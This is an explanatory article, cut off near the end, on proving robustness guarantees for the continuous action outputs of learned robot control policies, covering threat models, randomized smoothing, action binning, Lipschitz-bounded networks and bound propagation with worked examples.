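# Certified robustness for the continuous actions of learned control policies

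## What does it mean to certify the actions of a learned policy?

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that seeks proofs about a trained model's output when noise or deliberate tampering changes its input. Researchers developed most of its methods for image classifiers, to prove that the predicted label stays the same. A neural network that controls a robot outputs numbers, such as how far to move the hand and close the gripper, and an engineer wants to know how much those numbers can shift when glare, a dirty lens or a printed sticker alters the camera image.

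A policy is a function from observations to actions, and in current robot learning it is usually a neural network. An observation typically combines one or more camera images with the robot's joint readings. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and is built on a network already trained on images and text.

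Suppose a robot arm's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Each time the controller queries the policy, it returns an action chunk, which is a sequence of H = 8 future actions with D = 7 coordinates each. Three coordinates move the hand, three rotate it and one drives the gripper. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) builds a model with this output shape, OpenVLA-OFT, from the open model OpenVLA. On its simulated tasks, OpenVLA-OFT executes all eight actions before the next query. Other controllers execute only the first h actions, and the arm in this example has h = 4. Each query therefore yields 56 numbers, of which 28 go to the motors before the next query. A rollout, which is one complete run from the first query to success or failure, can easily contain dozens of queries.

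### Why the actions come in chunks

Speed is part of the answer. The original OpenVLA took a third of a second to produce one action on a data-centre GPU, far too slow for a robot that takes 25 commands a second. Kim and colleagues made the network produce a whole chunk of actions in one pass, which raised its throughput 26-fold.

The older argument for committing to several actions at a time concerns imitation. Most of these policies learn by copying human demonstrations, and small copying errors push the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, argued that committing to k actions at a time cuts the number of decisions by a factor of k and so gives errors fewer chances to build up. They also argued that when demonstrations contain pauses,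 a policy that picks one action at a time from the current image has no good way to tell when a pause should end. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced a widely used kind of policy that turns random noise into an action sequence, gives the example of a robot that has to push a block from below and can get there by going around it on the left or the right. A policy that draws every action separately may alternate between the two routes and jitter.

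These explanations have not held up very well. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested them on 90 simulated tasks and found that a policy that outputs one action at a time from an old image does at least as well as one that executes chunks. The human's action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier. They attribute part of the remaining benefit to an ensemble effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from images at many different delays. The practice itself seems undisputed, though, and by their account nearly every large robot policy since 2023 outputs chunks.

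The actions in a chunk are closely related because people move smoothly, and a policy trained on their demonstrations tends to reproduce that smoothness. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes neighbouring robot actions as often highly correlated, and the VLA it studies stores each coordinate's path over the chunk as a set of frequencies for this reason. In the running example, the eight values for the hand's height are better thought of as one curve than as eight separate decisions. Errors can be correlated too. All 56 numbers come from one observation, so one corrupted image can distort the whole curve, and the arm follows four steps of it before a new image arrives.

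### The goal, and four choices inside it

Write π for the policy and x for the undisturbed observation, with the instruction held fixed. The property to prove is

$$\text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{B}(x): \qquad d\big(\pi(x'),\, A_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \tau .$$

A certificate at an observation x proves that, for every perturbed observation in a set B(x), the policy outputs an action chunk within τ of a reference chunk A_ref, as measured by a distance d. The set B(x) is called the threat model, and τ is the tolerance. If the threat model is a ball around x, the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball for which the proof holds. A stricter tolerance generally means a smaller certified radius.

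A claim that a policy π has certified actions is definite only if it specifies the perturbation set, the distance, the reference action and the model that π stands for. Two papers that make different choices can both claim certified actions while proving statements that have little in common.

Three perturbation sets cover most of the work on images:

- The l2 ball of radius ε contains every x' with $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon$. It limits the total energy of the change, however that energy spreads over the image.
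- The l-infinity ball of radius ε contains every x' with $\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$. Every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε.
- The bounded patch contains every x' that equals x outside one region no larger than P × P pixels. Inside the region the pixels may take any value at all.

Certificates for l2 balls, l-infinity balls and patches cover very different changes to an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 0.03, a faint change, moves the image an l2 distance of about 11.6. A certificate for an l2 ball of radius 1 therefore covers a uniform shift of at most 0.0026 per value, less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, though it also covers a change in a single value from 0 to 1. Turning a patch of 38 by 38 pixels from black to white moves the image an l2 distance of about 66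 and an l-infinity distance of 1, far outside an l2 ball of radius 1 or an l-infinity ball of radius 0.03. A patch certificate, however, does not cover faint noise over the whole image.

The perturbation set can also extend over time. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) gives the attacker a single budget for the whole rollout, to use evenly or in one burst, and bounds the cumulative reward instead of the actions. *Beyond L_∞-Norm Sets* (2026) argues against any fixed budget, because a robot that is about to fall is more sensitive to the same disturbance than one that stands firmly. It instead looks for the largest perturbation set that keeps the loss of performance within a chosen tolerance. This is arguably closer to what an operator cares about, but the set differs from state to state.

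A poor choice of distance can make the guarantee meaningless. Let the gripper coordinate run from −1 (open) to +1 (closed), and let d be the average absolute difference over all 56 numbers. If the gripper command flips from closed to open in one of the eight actions and nothing else changes, d is 2/56, or about 0.036. This is within a tolerance of 0.05, even though the robot may drop the cup. Averaging over only the 28 executed numbers gives 0.071 if the flip is among them, which exceeds the tolerance. The largest single difference is 2, which exceeds any sensible tolerance, but using the maximum doesn't distinguish a harmless change in one number from a dangerous change of the same size.

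*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a certified defence against visual patches, divides each coordinate's difference by the furthest that coordinate could have moved within its valid range, then averages over the executed actions. The division puts positions and rotations on one scale, but because of the averaging, the full gripper flip still counts for only 1/28.

The obvious candidate for the reference action is π(x), the chunk that the same policy would have produced without the disturbance. Closeness to π(x) does not show that π(x) was a good action. For example, a useless policy that ignores its camera and always outputs the same chunk meets the formula with tolerance zero under every threat model. A certificate therefore means little without a task success rate next to it.

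In practice, a robot under attack receives only x', so it cannot compute π(x) at run time for comparison. Lu and colleagues instead use as their reference the policy's output on an image in which masks have overwritten the whole patch. Their proof relates the executed action chunk to that output. However, the masks may also cover something the robot needed to see, and Lu and colleagues claim guaranteed task success only under a further assumption about how rollouts with such actions end.

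The last choice is which model the robot runs. Randomized smoothing builds a new predictor (the smoothed model) from the outputs of the original network (the base model) on many noisy copies of the input. For classifiers, Gaussian noise yields an l2 radius around the input within which the smoothed model's label is guaranteed not to change. The proof covers only the smoothed model, so an operator who computes the certificate offline and then deploys the base model because it is faster has no guarantee about the robot's actions.

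Policies with random outputs raise a related problem. A diffusion policy starts from fresh noise at every query, so it can produce different action chunks from the same image. It has a single action for each image only if we fix the noise or replace the outputs with a statistic such as their median. OpenVLA-OFT avoids this problem because it outputs one chunk directly.

### Certificates and empirical defences

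The words "for every" in the formula distinguish a certificate from an empirical defence. An empirical defence changes the training, the network or the input to try to make the policy more robust, and its developers then measure its success under attacks or disturbances they have chosen. Even when the measurement is careful and the improvement is real, the result covers only the cases tested.

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026), which is mainly about combining overlapping chunks by their median, includes an experiment that shows how much this can matter. A simulated arm under a diffusion policy had to move a can into a bin, and it succeeded in 98.5% of runs without interference. A patch that other researchers had published cut that to 17.5%. Jiang then fine-tuned the policy's encoder, which turns camera images into internal features, on images containing this patch, and success under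 the patch rose to 53.5%. The fine-tuning recovered 44% of the loss but lowered success on clean images by 1.5 percentage points.

Jiang then optimised the patch better. The original policy succeeded in 2.5% of runs against the stronger patch and the fine-tuned policy in 9.5%, a recovery of 7.3%. On another task, seating a nut on a peg, the recovery fell from 59.6% to 25.8%. The defence had looked good against a published attack that was much weaker than an attack of its kind can be.

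Jiang found that the fine-tuning had made the encoder less sensitive, not just hidden the weakness from the attacker's search. The patch moved the encoder's internal features only 15% to 28% as far as before. But a weaker response to one known patch does not limit the damage from the worst patch. Training against patches regenerated at every step did worse still, recovering 15.6% of the loss under the published patch and 3.6% under the strong one. These results come from one defence recipe in simulation, with the patch drawn into the image instead of printed, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to other systems. On any system, though, a score against a fixed attack is only an upper bound on performance against the worst attack.

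Most current defences for VLAs are of this empirical kind. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains against disturbances of images, instructions, actions and surroundings, and reports average gains across 17 perturbations of 12.6 percentage points on the VLA π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 28 perturbation types and trains first on disturbed data, then on clean data. Its gains on π0 were up to 16.5 points for perturbations seen in training and 5.6 for unseen ones. On a physical arm, *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, but more than half of the trials still failed.

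These gains are useful, and for many disturbances nothing better exists. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey from April, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) list certified robustness for embodied trajectories as an open problem. They note that an attacker can disturb images, words and joint readings together, and that the robot has little time for slow checks between actions. They also want certificates to cover entire trajectories, since small errors at each step compound. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey from August, also calls for this, because a perturbation that is tiny at every step can still cause a large drift over a long task, which a norm on one image cannot capture. The certificate of Lu and colleagues, also from August, covers complete rollouts, but only against patches and textures that stay within a fixed size in the image.

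## Why does a certificate for labels not bound an action?

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size and design and is an obvious method to try on a policy with billions of parameters. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard proof, which certifies a label. Most of the proof carries over to actions, but one step does not.

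### The Gaussian bound and the label certificate

A smoothed classifier is built from a base classifier f. It makes many copies of an image x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose f labels a noisy copy "cup" with probability p, and an attacker shifts the image by some δ of l2 length ε before the noise is added. The certificate depends on how far this shift can lower the probability of "cup".

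The noisy copies that f labels "cup" form some set S in the space of images. We know nothing about S except that a noisy copy of x lands in it with probability p. The shift multiplies the density of noisy copies at a point z by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)-\varepsilon^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift. Points ahead become more likely and points behind become less likely. The set that loses the most probability therefore consists of the points furthest behind, up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the worst set to have probability p before the shift, its boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of x. The shift moves the centre of the noise towards that boundary by ε/σ standard deviations. So for every δ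 of length ε, with G standing for the noise,

$$P\big(f(x+\delta+G)=\text{cup}\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

With p = 0.9, the probability of "cup" is at least 0.78 after a shift of half a σ and at least 0.61 after one σ. It can fall to 0.5 at 1.28σ. By the same argument, a label's probability can rise from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ).

To get the certificate, let the top label have probability at least p_A and every other label at most p_B. The top label stays ahead as long as its lower bound exceeds the upper bound of the runner-up, which holds for every shift shorter than

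$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.32. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any longer shift, the smoothed label changes for some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It guesses the top label from 100 noisy copies, then uses 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. It takes one minus this lower bound as the upper bound on the runner-up's probability, so it abstains unless the lower bound exceeds 1/2. On ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of the test images, and at radius 3 for 12%. Certifying each image took 110 seconds.

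### What an action lacks

Nothing in the Gaussian bound itself is particular to labels. The trouble starts with the step from the bound to the certificate.

Suppose the robot arm's policy outputs a hand height of about 0.300 on a scale from −1 to +1, and that under noise this number varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. The policy is steady, but a vote over its outputs is useless. A classifier has a finite set of outputs, so with enough noisy copies, some label must get many votes. With the arm's policy, one noisy copy gives 0.3021, another gives 0.2987, and nearly every value gets a single vote. p_A is therefore close to zero and the procedure abstains, just as it would for a policy whose outputs scattered over the whole range.

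Continuous actions also lack the margin that labels have. A label stays exactly the same as long as it remains more probable than the runner-up, so a bound on the probabilities can certify the output. An action can move a little under any disturbance, however small, and the gap in probability between its most common value and the second most common, if these exist, is unrelated to how far it moves.

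Finally, a label is either right or wrong, with no near misses, and the 49% above counts images with the correct label. For an action, the size of the error matters. A height of 0.301 is as good as 0.300 for almost any task, but a height of 0.5 may miss the cup, and somewhere between them the error starts to matter. The label certificate in effect sets the tolerance τ to zero, under a distance that is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for all others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey, notes that most work on randomized smoothing assumes the outputs are class probabilities, which simplifies the analysis and is realistic for classifiers.

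### Cutting the action into bins

The obvious fix is to turn the numbers into labels. Many VLAs already do this because they were built from language models, which output tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The original model in *OpenVLA* (2024) divides each coordinate's range, between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, into 256 bins of equal width and assigns them the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (September 2026) still calls this kind of binning simple and widely used. The policy in the running example outputs numbers directly, but an engineer could round them to the same bins afterwards.

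A token certificate does bound the action as strictly as possible, because if the token can't change, neither can the value it decodes to. But even a steady policy rarely gets such a certificate.

With 256 bins on the range from −1 to +1, each bin is about 0.008 wide. Suppose the output is 0.25, a bin edge. Half of the noisy copies fall into the bin below and half into the bin above, so both labels have probability 0.5 and the certified radius is zero. Yet the two bins decode to values only 0.008 apart, or 0.4 millimetres if the full range represents ten centimetres of hand movement.

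This can happen wherever the output falls in a bin. With a scatter of 0.01, even an output in the exact middle of a bin has only 30% of its noisy copies there and 23% in each neighbour. No bin has a majority, so the procedure abstains. Even with the exact runner-up probability, the formula would give a radius of only 0.12σ. A policy five times steadier, with a scatter of 0.002, gets a radius of about 1.6σ in the middle of a bin and zero at the edge. The policy is equally steady in both places, so the difference in radius comes only from the arbitrary placement of the bin edges.

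Wider bins only partly solve the problem. With eight bins, far fewer outputs fall near an edge, but rounding alone can now move the action by 0.125, or about six millimetres in the same example. Crossing an edge also moves the decoded value by 0.25.

Failing to get a certificate also doesn't show how far the action could move. The token might change, and the new token could be the next bin or the one at the far end of the range. *MolmoAct* (2025), which presents a VLA with its own action tokens, points out that bins are ordered, whereas arbitrary language tokens are effectively unrelated. It gives adjacent bins tokens with similar characters, so that training has a better starting point. This may well help the network learn, but it doesn't change the certificate, because the vote counts only identical labels.

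Newer tokenizers still have this problem, but in a different form. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes FAST as converting the chunk into frequencies, rounding the coefficients and merging common combinations into single tokens. This leaves fewer tokens to certify, but changing one coefficient changes a coordinate's path over the whole chunk. OAT, another tokenizer, orders its tokens from coarse to fine. A label certificate treats these tokens alike, even though an early token presumably moves the action much more than a late one.

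### Many tokens at once

Simple binning gives one token for every step and coordinate, so the running example needs 56. *OAT* (2026) notes that long chunks can need hundreds. If each of the 56 tokens has a certificate at 99% of observations and the failures are independent, all 56 have certificates at 0.99⁵⁶, or 57%, of observations. The failures probably aren't independent, since all the tokens come from one image, and without that assumption the joint figure could be anywhere from 44% to 99%. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) uses chunks of five steps with 14 coordinates each, which makes 70 tokens. At the same 99% rate and with independent failures, all 70 would have certificates at 49% of observations.

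An engineer might reasonably care only about the 28 numbers that the arm executes. All 28 would have certificates at 75% of queries. But over a rollout of twenty queries, the chance that every executed number has a certificate is about 0.4%, again assuming independence.

Each certificate also relies on an estimate that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Across 56 tokens, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could reach 5.6%, so keeping the total at 0.1% requires a much higher confidence level for each token.

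Many token-based VLAs are also autoregressive, so each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the arm can go around an obstacle on either side, and under noise the first token points left in 60% of the copies and right in 40%. Every later token that differs between the two routes then splits in roughly the same proportion, and a 60% majority gives a radius of only 0.25σ. If all noisy copies instead continue from the winning first token, the later votes may be nearly unanimous, but they only count if the first token can't change. The radius for the chunk is the smallest radius of any token in it, so one early token near a bin edge is enough to lose the certificate for the whole chunk.

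### Identical outputs under different masks

Certificates against visual patches face the same obstacle, even though they use no Gaussian noise. Several, such as PatchCleanser, mask different parts of the image and compare the resulting labels. If the masks are large enough and placed densely enough, at least one hides the patch completely. So if all the masked images get the same label, that label matches one the patch could not influence.

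A photograph of a cup usually keeps its label when a mask covers part of the table. But a mask might change a policy's height output from 0.300 to 0.301, which counts as a disagreement under a rule that demands identical outputs. Such changes also occur on clean images, so the rule rejects nearly every chunk whether or not there is an attack. Lu and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing exact agreement with a measured degree of consistency. Rounding outputs to bins doesn't solve the problem. If each of the 28 executed numbers stays in its bin under a given mask 99% of the time, a single comparison passes about 75% of the time, and a grid of 64 masks requires many such comparisons at every query.

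### Certifying the kind of output instead

A better way to use labels is to sort outputs into a few classes before voting. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer in text, using a second model, called an oracle, to assign each output to a class. The vote and the certificate then apply to the class. If every distinct answer were its own class, the votes would be spread over too many classes for any to win clearly. Binned chunks have the same problem, since 56 tokens with 256 values each allow about 10¹³⁵ different chunks.

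The oracle can judge whether an answer is harmful, group answers that mean the same thing, or map a robot policy's output to one of a few commands, such as moving the base forward, stopping it or closing the gripper. In the last case, the oracle may only have to correct typing errors.

The oracle can of course be wrong. Let q be the probability that it assigns the winning class, e its error rate and p the probability that the class is really the right one for the output. With two classes and errors equally likely in both directions,

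$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

If q is above one half and e is below one half, p is at least q, so ignoring the oracle's errors gives a valid, slightly conservative radius.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption about the direction of the oracle's errors. Suppose an oracle labels every safe command correctly but also labels 20% of the unsafe ones as safe. If only half of the noisy outputs are really safe, the oracle labels 60% of them safe, and the formula for the radius gives 0.25σ where the true answer is zero. For a robot, mistaking unsafe commands for safe ones seems like the more worrying kind of error. The certificate still holds for the oracle's label, since the policy and the oracle together form a classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

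#### The sampling cost

Seferis and colleagues also asked how many noisy copies one really needs. They derived an approximation for the share of the ideal certified radius that survives with n samples, on average over inputs:

$$1-1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where z_α is about 3.29 at a confidence of 99.9%. It assumes that the winning class usually has a probability of at least 0.7. The formula predicts that 100 samples give 56% of the radius available with 1,000 samples, and 49% of the radius available with 10,000.

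They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images, with a separate language model, Gemma 2, as the oracle. The task was to certify that LLaVA's answers to a set of harmful requests stay harmless when someone disturbs the accompanying image. The measured figures were about 60% and 50%, close to the prediction. The share of requests with a certificate at a given radius fell less, by about 10% compared with 1,000 samples and 15% compared with 10,000.

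So 100 samples achieve a lot, but whether the loss is "minimal", as described in the abstract, depends on what the radius is for. Losing half the radius matters a lot if the disturbance is near the limit. The number of samples also limits the radius for any policy. Even if all samples agree, 100 samples certify at most 1.5σ at this confidence level, and 1,000 certify at most 2.5σ.

On four data-centre GPUs, up to about 50 samples took 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took around 38 seconds. The smaller counts are fast because the noisy copies can run in parallel. At 25 commands a second, the four actions that the arm executes between queries last 0.16 seconds. The GPU timings are for a model that writes text answers, and a policy that outputs its chunk in one pass should be faster per copy. The experiments included no robot policy, so they don't show whether one would be fast enough.

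#### When a class is enough

Certifying the class is right when the decision is between a few options, such as whether a mobile robot stops or goes, or whether a gripper opens or closes. In the running example, a label certificate suits the eight gripper values in each chunk quite well, but not the other 48 numbers.

Even a stop-or-go vote needs a rule for abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can push the majority's share so close to one half that a vote with limited samples often abstains. If the robot stops whenever the vote abstains, the attacker can halt it but can't easily make it go. Stopping is acceptable for a warehouse cart but riskier for an arm holding a pan of hot oil.

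Certifying the class of an action is not enough when the size of the movement matters. The class "move the hand towards the cup" includes both a chunk that stops next to the cup and one that knocks it over, and an attacker can choose between them without violating the certificate. A smaller problem is that the vote returns a class, but the motors need numbers. If the vote returns "go" and the robot then executes the base model's chunk for the image it received, that chunk may belong to the losing class. This can't happen with a fixed list of commands, because each class is a single command.

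### From labels to regions

The Gaussian bound also works for actions. The set S held the noisy images that f labels "cup", but the argument used only the probability of S. The same argument therefore holds for a set defined by any yes-or-no question about the output, such as "Is the hand height between 0.28 and 0.32?" This avoids the problem with bin edges, because the engineer can centre the interval on the policy's output and make it as wide as the task allows.

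For any region C of outputs, chosen before drawing the samples used to estimate p, let p be the probability that π(x + G) lies in C. Then for every shift δ of length at most ε,

$$P\big(\pi(x+\delta+G)\in C\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The steady policy described earlier has outputs around 0.300 with a scatter of 0.01. The vote over 256 bins gave no certificate for this policy, but the interval from 0.28 to 0.32 contains about 95% of its noisy outputs, and still contains at least 88% after the input shifts by half a σ.

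*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to certify the corners of an object detector's bounding boxes, with the yes-or-no question being whether a coordinate lies below a threshold. The region of outputs that count as a yes could also be a set of whole action chunks. But the bound would still apply to the share of noisy outputs that land in the region, and the robot must execute one action. For a single coordinate, the median works because it must lie in any interval that contains more than half of the values.

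## What can be proved from the policy network's weights?

An engineer who runs a policy usually has its weights, which determine how the output responds to any change in the input. Methods that use the weights bound the numbers in an action directly, with no votes, bins or sampling error, and the proof covers the network the robot runs rather than a smoothed version of it. Lipschitz bounds summarise the whole network in one number, while bound propagation follows a particular set of inputs through it layer by layer. Both work well on small networks with few inputs but are harder to use with camera images.

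### Lipschitz bounds

A network f has the Lipschitz bound γ, in the l2 distance, if

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2 \le \gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Once γ is known, dividing the action tolerance τ by γ gives the certified radius. No disturbance of l2 length up to τ/γ can move the action by more than τ. With γ = 5 and τ = 0.1, the radius is 0.02. The bound holds at every observation, including untested ones, and the robot needs no extra computation between queries.

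Finding the smallest valid γ is NP-hard, so in practice researchers settle for an upper bound. The simplest one treats each layer separately. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix stretches a change by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, and the ReLU doesn't stretch it at all. For a network with M layers, therefore,

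$$\gamma \le \|W_1\|_2\cdot\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_M\|_2 .$$

This product is often far too large, because it multiplies the largest stretch of every layer even when different layers stretch different directions most. Suppose one layer triples changes in the first coordinate and divides changes in the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Together the two layers never enlarge a change, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 9. With ten layers alternating this way, the true constant is still 1 and the product is 59,049.

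### Networks built to meet a chosen bound

A designer can also choose γ first and use only layers that can't exceed it. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared four kinds of layer with a bound of 1, which scaling factors then turn into a network with bound γ:

- Spectral normalization divides each matrix by its largest stretch. The other directions may shrink a lot, so a deep network can end up much less responsive than γ allows.
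- The almost orthogonal (AOL) layer rescales the matrix so that most directions tend to keep roughly their length.
- The Cayley layer uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length exactly.
- The Sandwich layer puts an activation function between two matrices and bounds the combination. Individual matrices in the resulting network may stretch by more than 1, as long as the whole doesn't exceed its bound.

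The first task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there, using a torque between −1 and +1 newton metres. The policy that performs best without disturbances flips the torque abruptly at certain angles and speeds, which makes it fragile. A Sandwich policy with γ = 4 scored −157 on average, against −153 for an unconstrained network (higher is better). When the observations arrived a tenth of a second late, or an attacker shifted them by an l2 distance of 0.11, only the bounded policy could keep the pendulum up. The bound is also informative here, since it limits the change in torque from such an attack to 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 newton metres, or 22% of the torque range. Performance suffered with γ = 3, probably because the policy could no longer change the torque sharply enough.

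The second task was the video game Pong, played from greyscale images. Scores range from −21 to 21, and the unconstrained network scored 20.1. With γ = 10, spectral normalization scored −19.4 and AOL −16.9, so these policies lost almost every point even without an attack. Cayley scored 17.8 and Sandwich 19.5. The smallest l2 attack that made the unconstrained policy lose had an average size of 19.5, compared with 154 for Cayley and more than 200 for Sandwich. Spectral normalization needed γ = 100 to score 14.8, and at that setting it was barely harder to attack than the unconstrained network.

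The loss in clean performance therefore depends heavily on how the designer enforces the bound. But these attack sizes are measured rather than certified. Pong moves are also discrete, so the Lipschitz bound there limits the scores the policy uses to choose a move, not a continuous action.

#### Lipschitz bounds for copied behaviour

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to policies that learn from demonstrations. It uses the infinity norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The product L of these norms limits the change in every output to L times the largest change in any input. To bound the l2 length of the whole action change, the paper multiplies L by the number of outputs, m. Multiplying by the square root of m would be enough, and for an action with seven coordinates it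 would reduce the factor from 7 to about 2.6.

In Wu and colleagues' method, each layer has a trainable cap on its infinity norm, and the training loss adds a penalty whenever the product of the caps exceeds a target. Multiplying the final caps after training still gives a valid bound, but it may be somewhat above the target. Wu and colleagues report rewards under attack but no numerical certificates for the actions. They also derive a bound on lost reward under assumptions about the environment.

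The policies were trained on 100 demonstration runs per task, from expert policies in four simulated environments. Their inputs were state readings such as joint angles and speeds, each of which could be off by the noise size given below. The worst reward is the lowest of the average rewards under random noise and two kinds of trained attack.

| Task | Target bound | Noise size | Clean reward, ordinary | Clean reward, bounded | Worst reward, ordinary | Worst reward, bounded |
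|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 0.03 | 3340 | 3330 | 889 | 1094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 0.03 | 4378 | 4370 | 1394 | 2268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 0.03 | 5399 | 5313 | 2348 | 3548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 0.10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The bounded policies lost at most about 2% of the clean reward and did better in the worst case on all four tasks. But individual runs varied widely. The attacked Walker2D policy averaged 2,268, with a standard deviation of 1,689.

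If training met these targets exactly, Hopper's action could change by at most 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, which rules out very little on an action range from −1 to +1. The limit for Walker2D would be 0.9 on the same range. For Humanoid it would be 0.15 on a range of −0.4 to +0.4, which is a real constraint, and Humanoid also had the largest gain in worst-case reward. That pattern may be a coincidence, since these are three different robots. A Lipschitz penalty can still improve measured robustness where the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

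### The scale problem with images

A Lipschitz bound limits the change in the action to γ times the l2 length of the change in the image, and the l2 length of a faint change across the whole image grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 values. If each changes by 1/255, or one 8-bit step, the l2 length of the change is √21,168/255, or about 0.57. With γ = 5, the bound allows the action to change by up to 2.9. Each action coordinate in the running example lies between −1 and +1 and so can't move by more than 2, which means the certificate proves nothing. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same change per value has length 1.5 and the bound allows 7.6.

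For a policy that reads ten joint sensors instead of a camera, the same change of 1/255 in every input has length 0.012. With the same γ, the action can move by at most 0.06, or 3% of its range, which is a useful guarantee.

Bounding the largest input change directly, as Wu and colleagues do, avoids the square root but doesn't solve the problem. If every first-layer unit is connected to the whole image, each has 21,168 weights, and the sum of their absolute values is large unless nearly all are tiny.

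Certifying a tolerance of 0.1 on the 84-pixel image would require γ to be 0.175 or less. A policy under this bound could still handle large, clearly visible objects, but it would have to nearly ignore small, faint ones. Suppose a cup covers 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the table by 0.5 in every colour channel. If the cup moves by one pixel, the image changes by an l2 distance of 3.9, so the action can change by up to 0.68, which is plenty. But if an object covers 3 by 3 pixels and differs from the background by only 0.05, moving it somewhere else entirely changes the image by 0.37 and the action by at most 0.06. These calculations don't show whether training would find a good policy under so tight a bound, and the Pong results suggest that the choice of layer would matter a lot.

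### Pushing a box of inputs through a network

A Lipschitz bound has to hold at the steepest point in the network's input space, even if the robot never receives an observation near that point. Interval bound propagation applies only to a box around one observation, and bounds the values each unit can take for inputs in that box.

Take a controller with two state readings, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one motor command y:

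$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2 .$$

At x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.2, the hidden units are 0.5 and 0.1, so y = 0.4. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the ReLU sets negative values to 0, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives a lower bound of 0 on the action y, and subtracting the smallest h₂ from the largest h₁ gives an upper bound of 0.7.

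The interval is valid but too wide, because interval propagation treats the two hidden units as independent even though they share their inputs. The smallest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.2 and the largest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.4, so the two can't occur together.

Linear bound propagation remembers this by bounding every unit with straight lines in the original inputs. The unit h₁ is always active in this box, so it equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. For h₂, write z = x₁ − x₂, which runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The ReLU never falls below the line z, and over this range it never rises above the line 0.75z + 0.075, which joins its two end points. Substituting these lines gives

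$$y \ge x_1+x_2-0.75(x_1-x_2)-0.075 = 0.25x_1+1.75x_2-0.075,$$

$$y \le x_1+x_2-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2 .$$

Over the box, the lower expression is never below 0.15 and the upper one never above 0.6.

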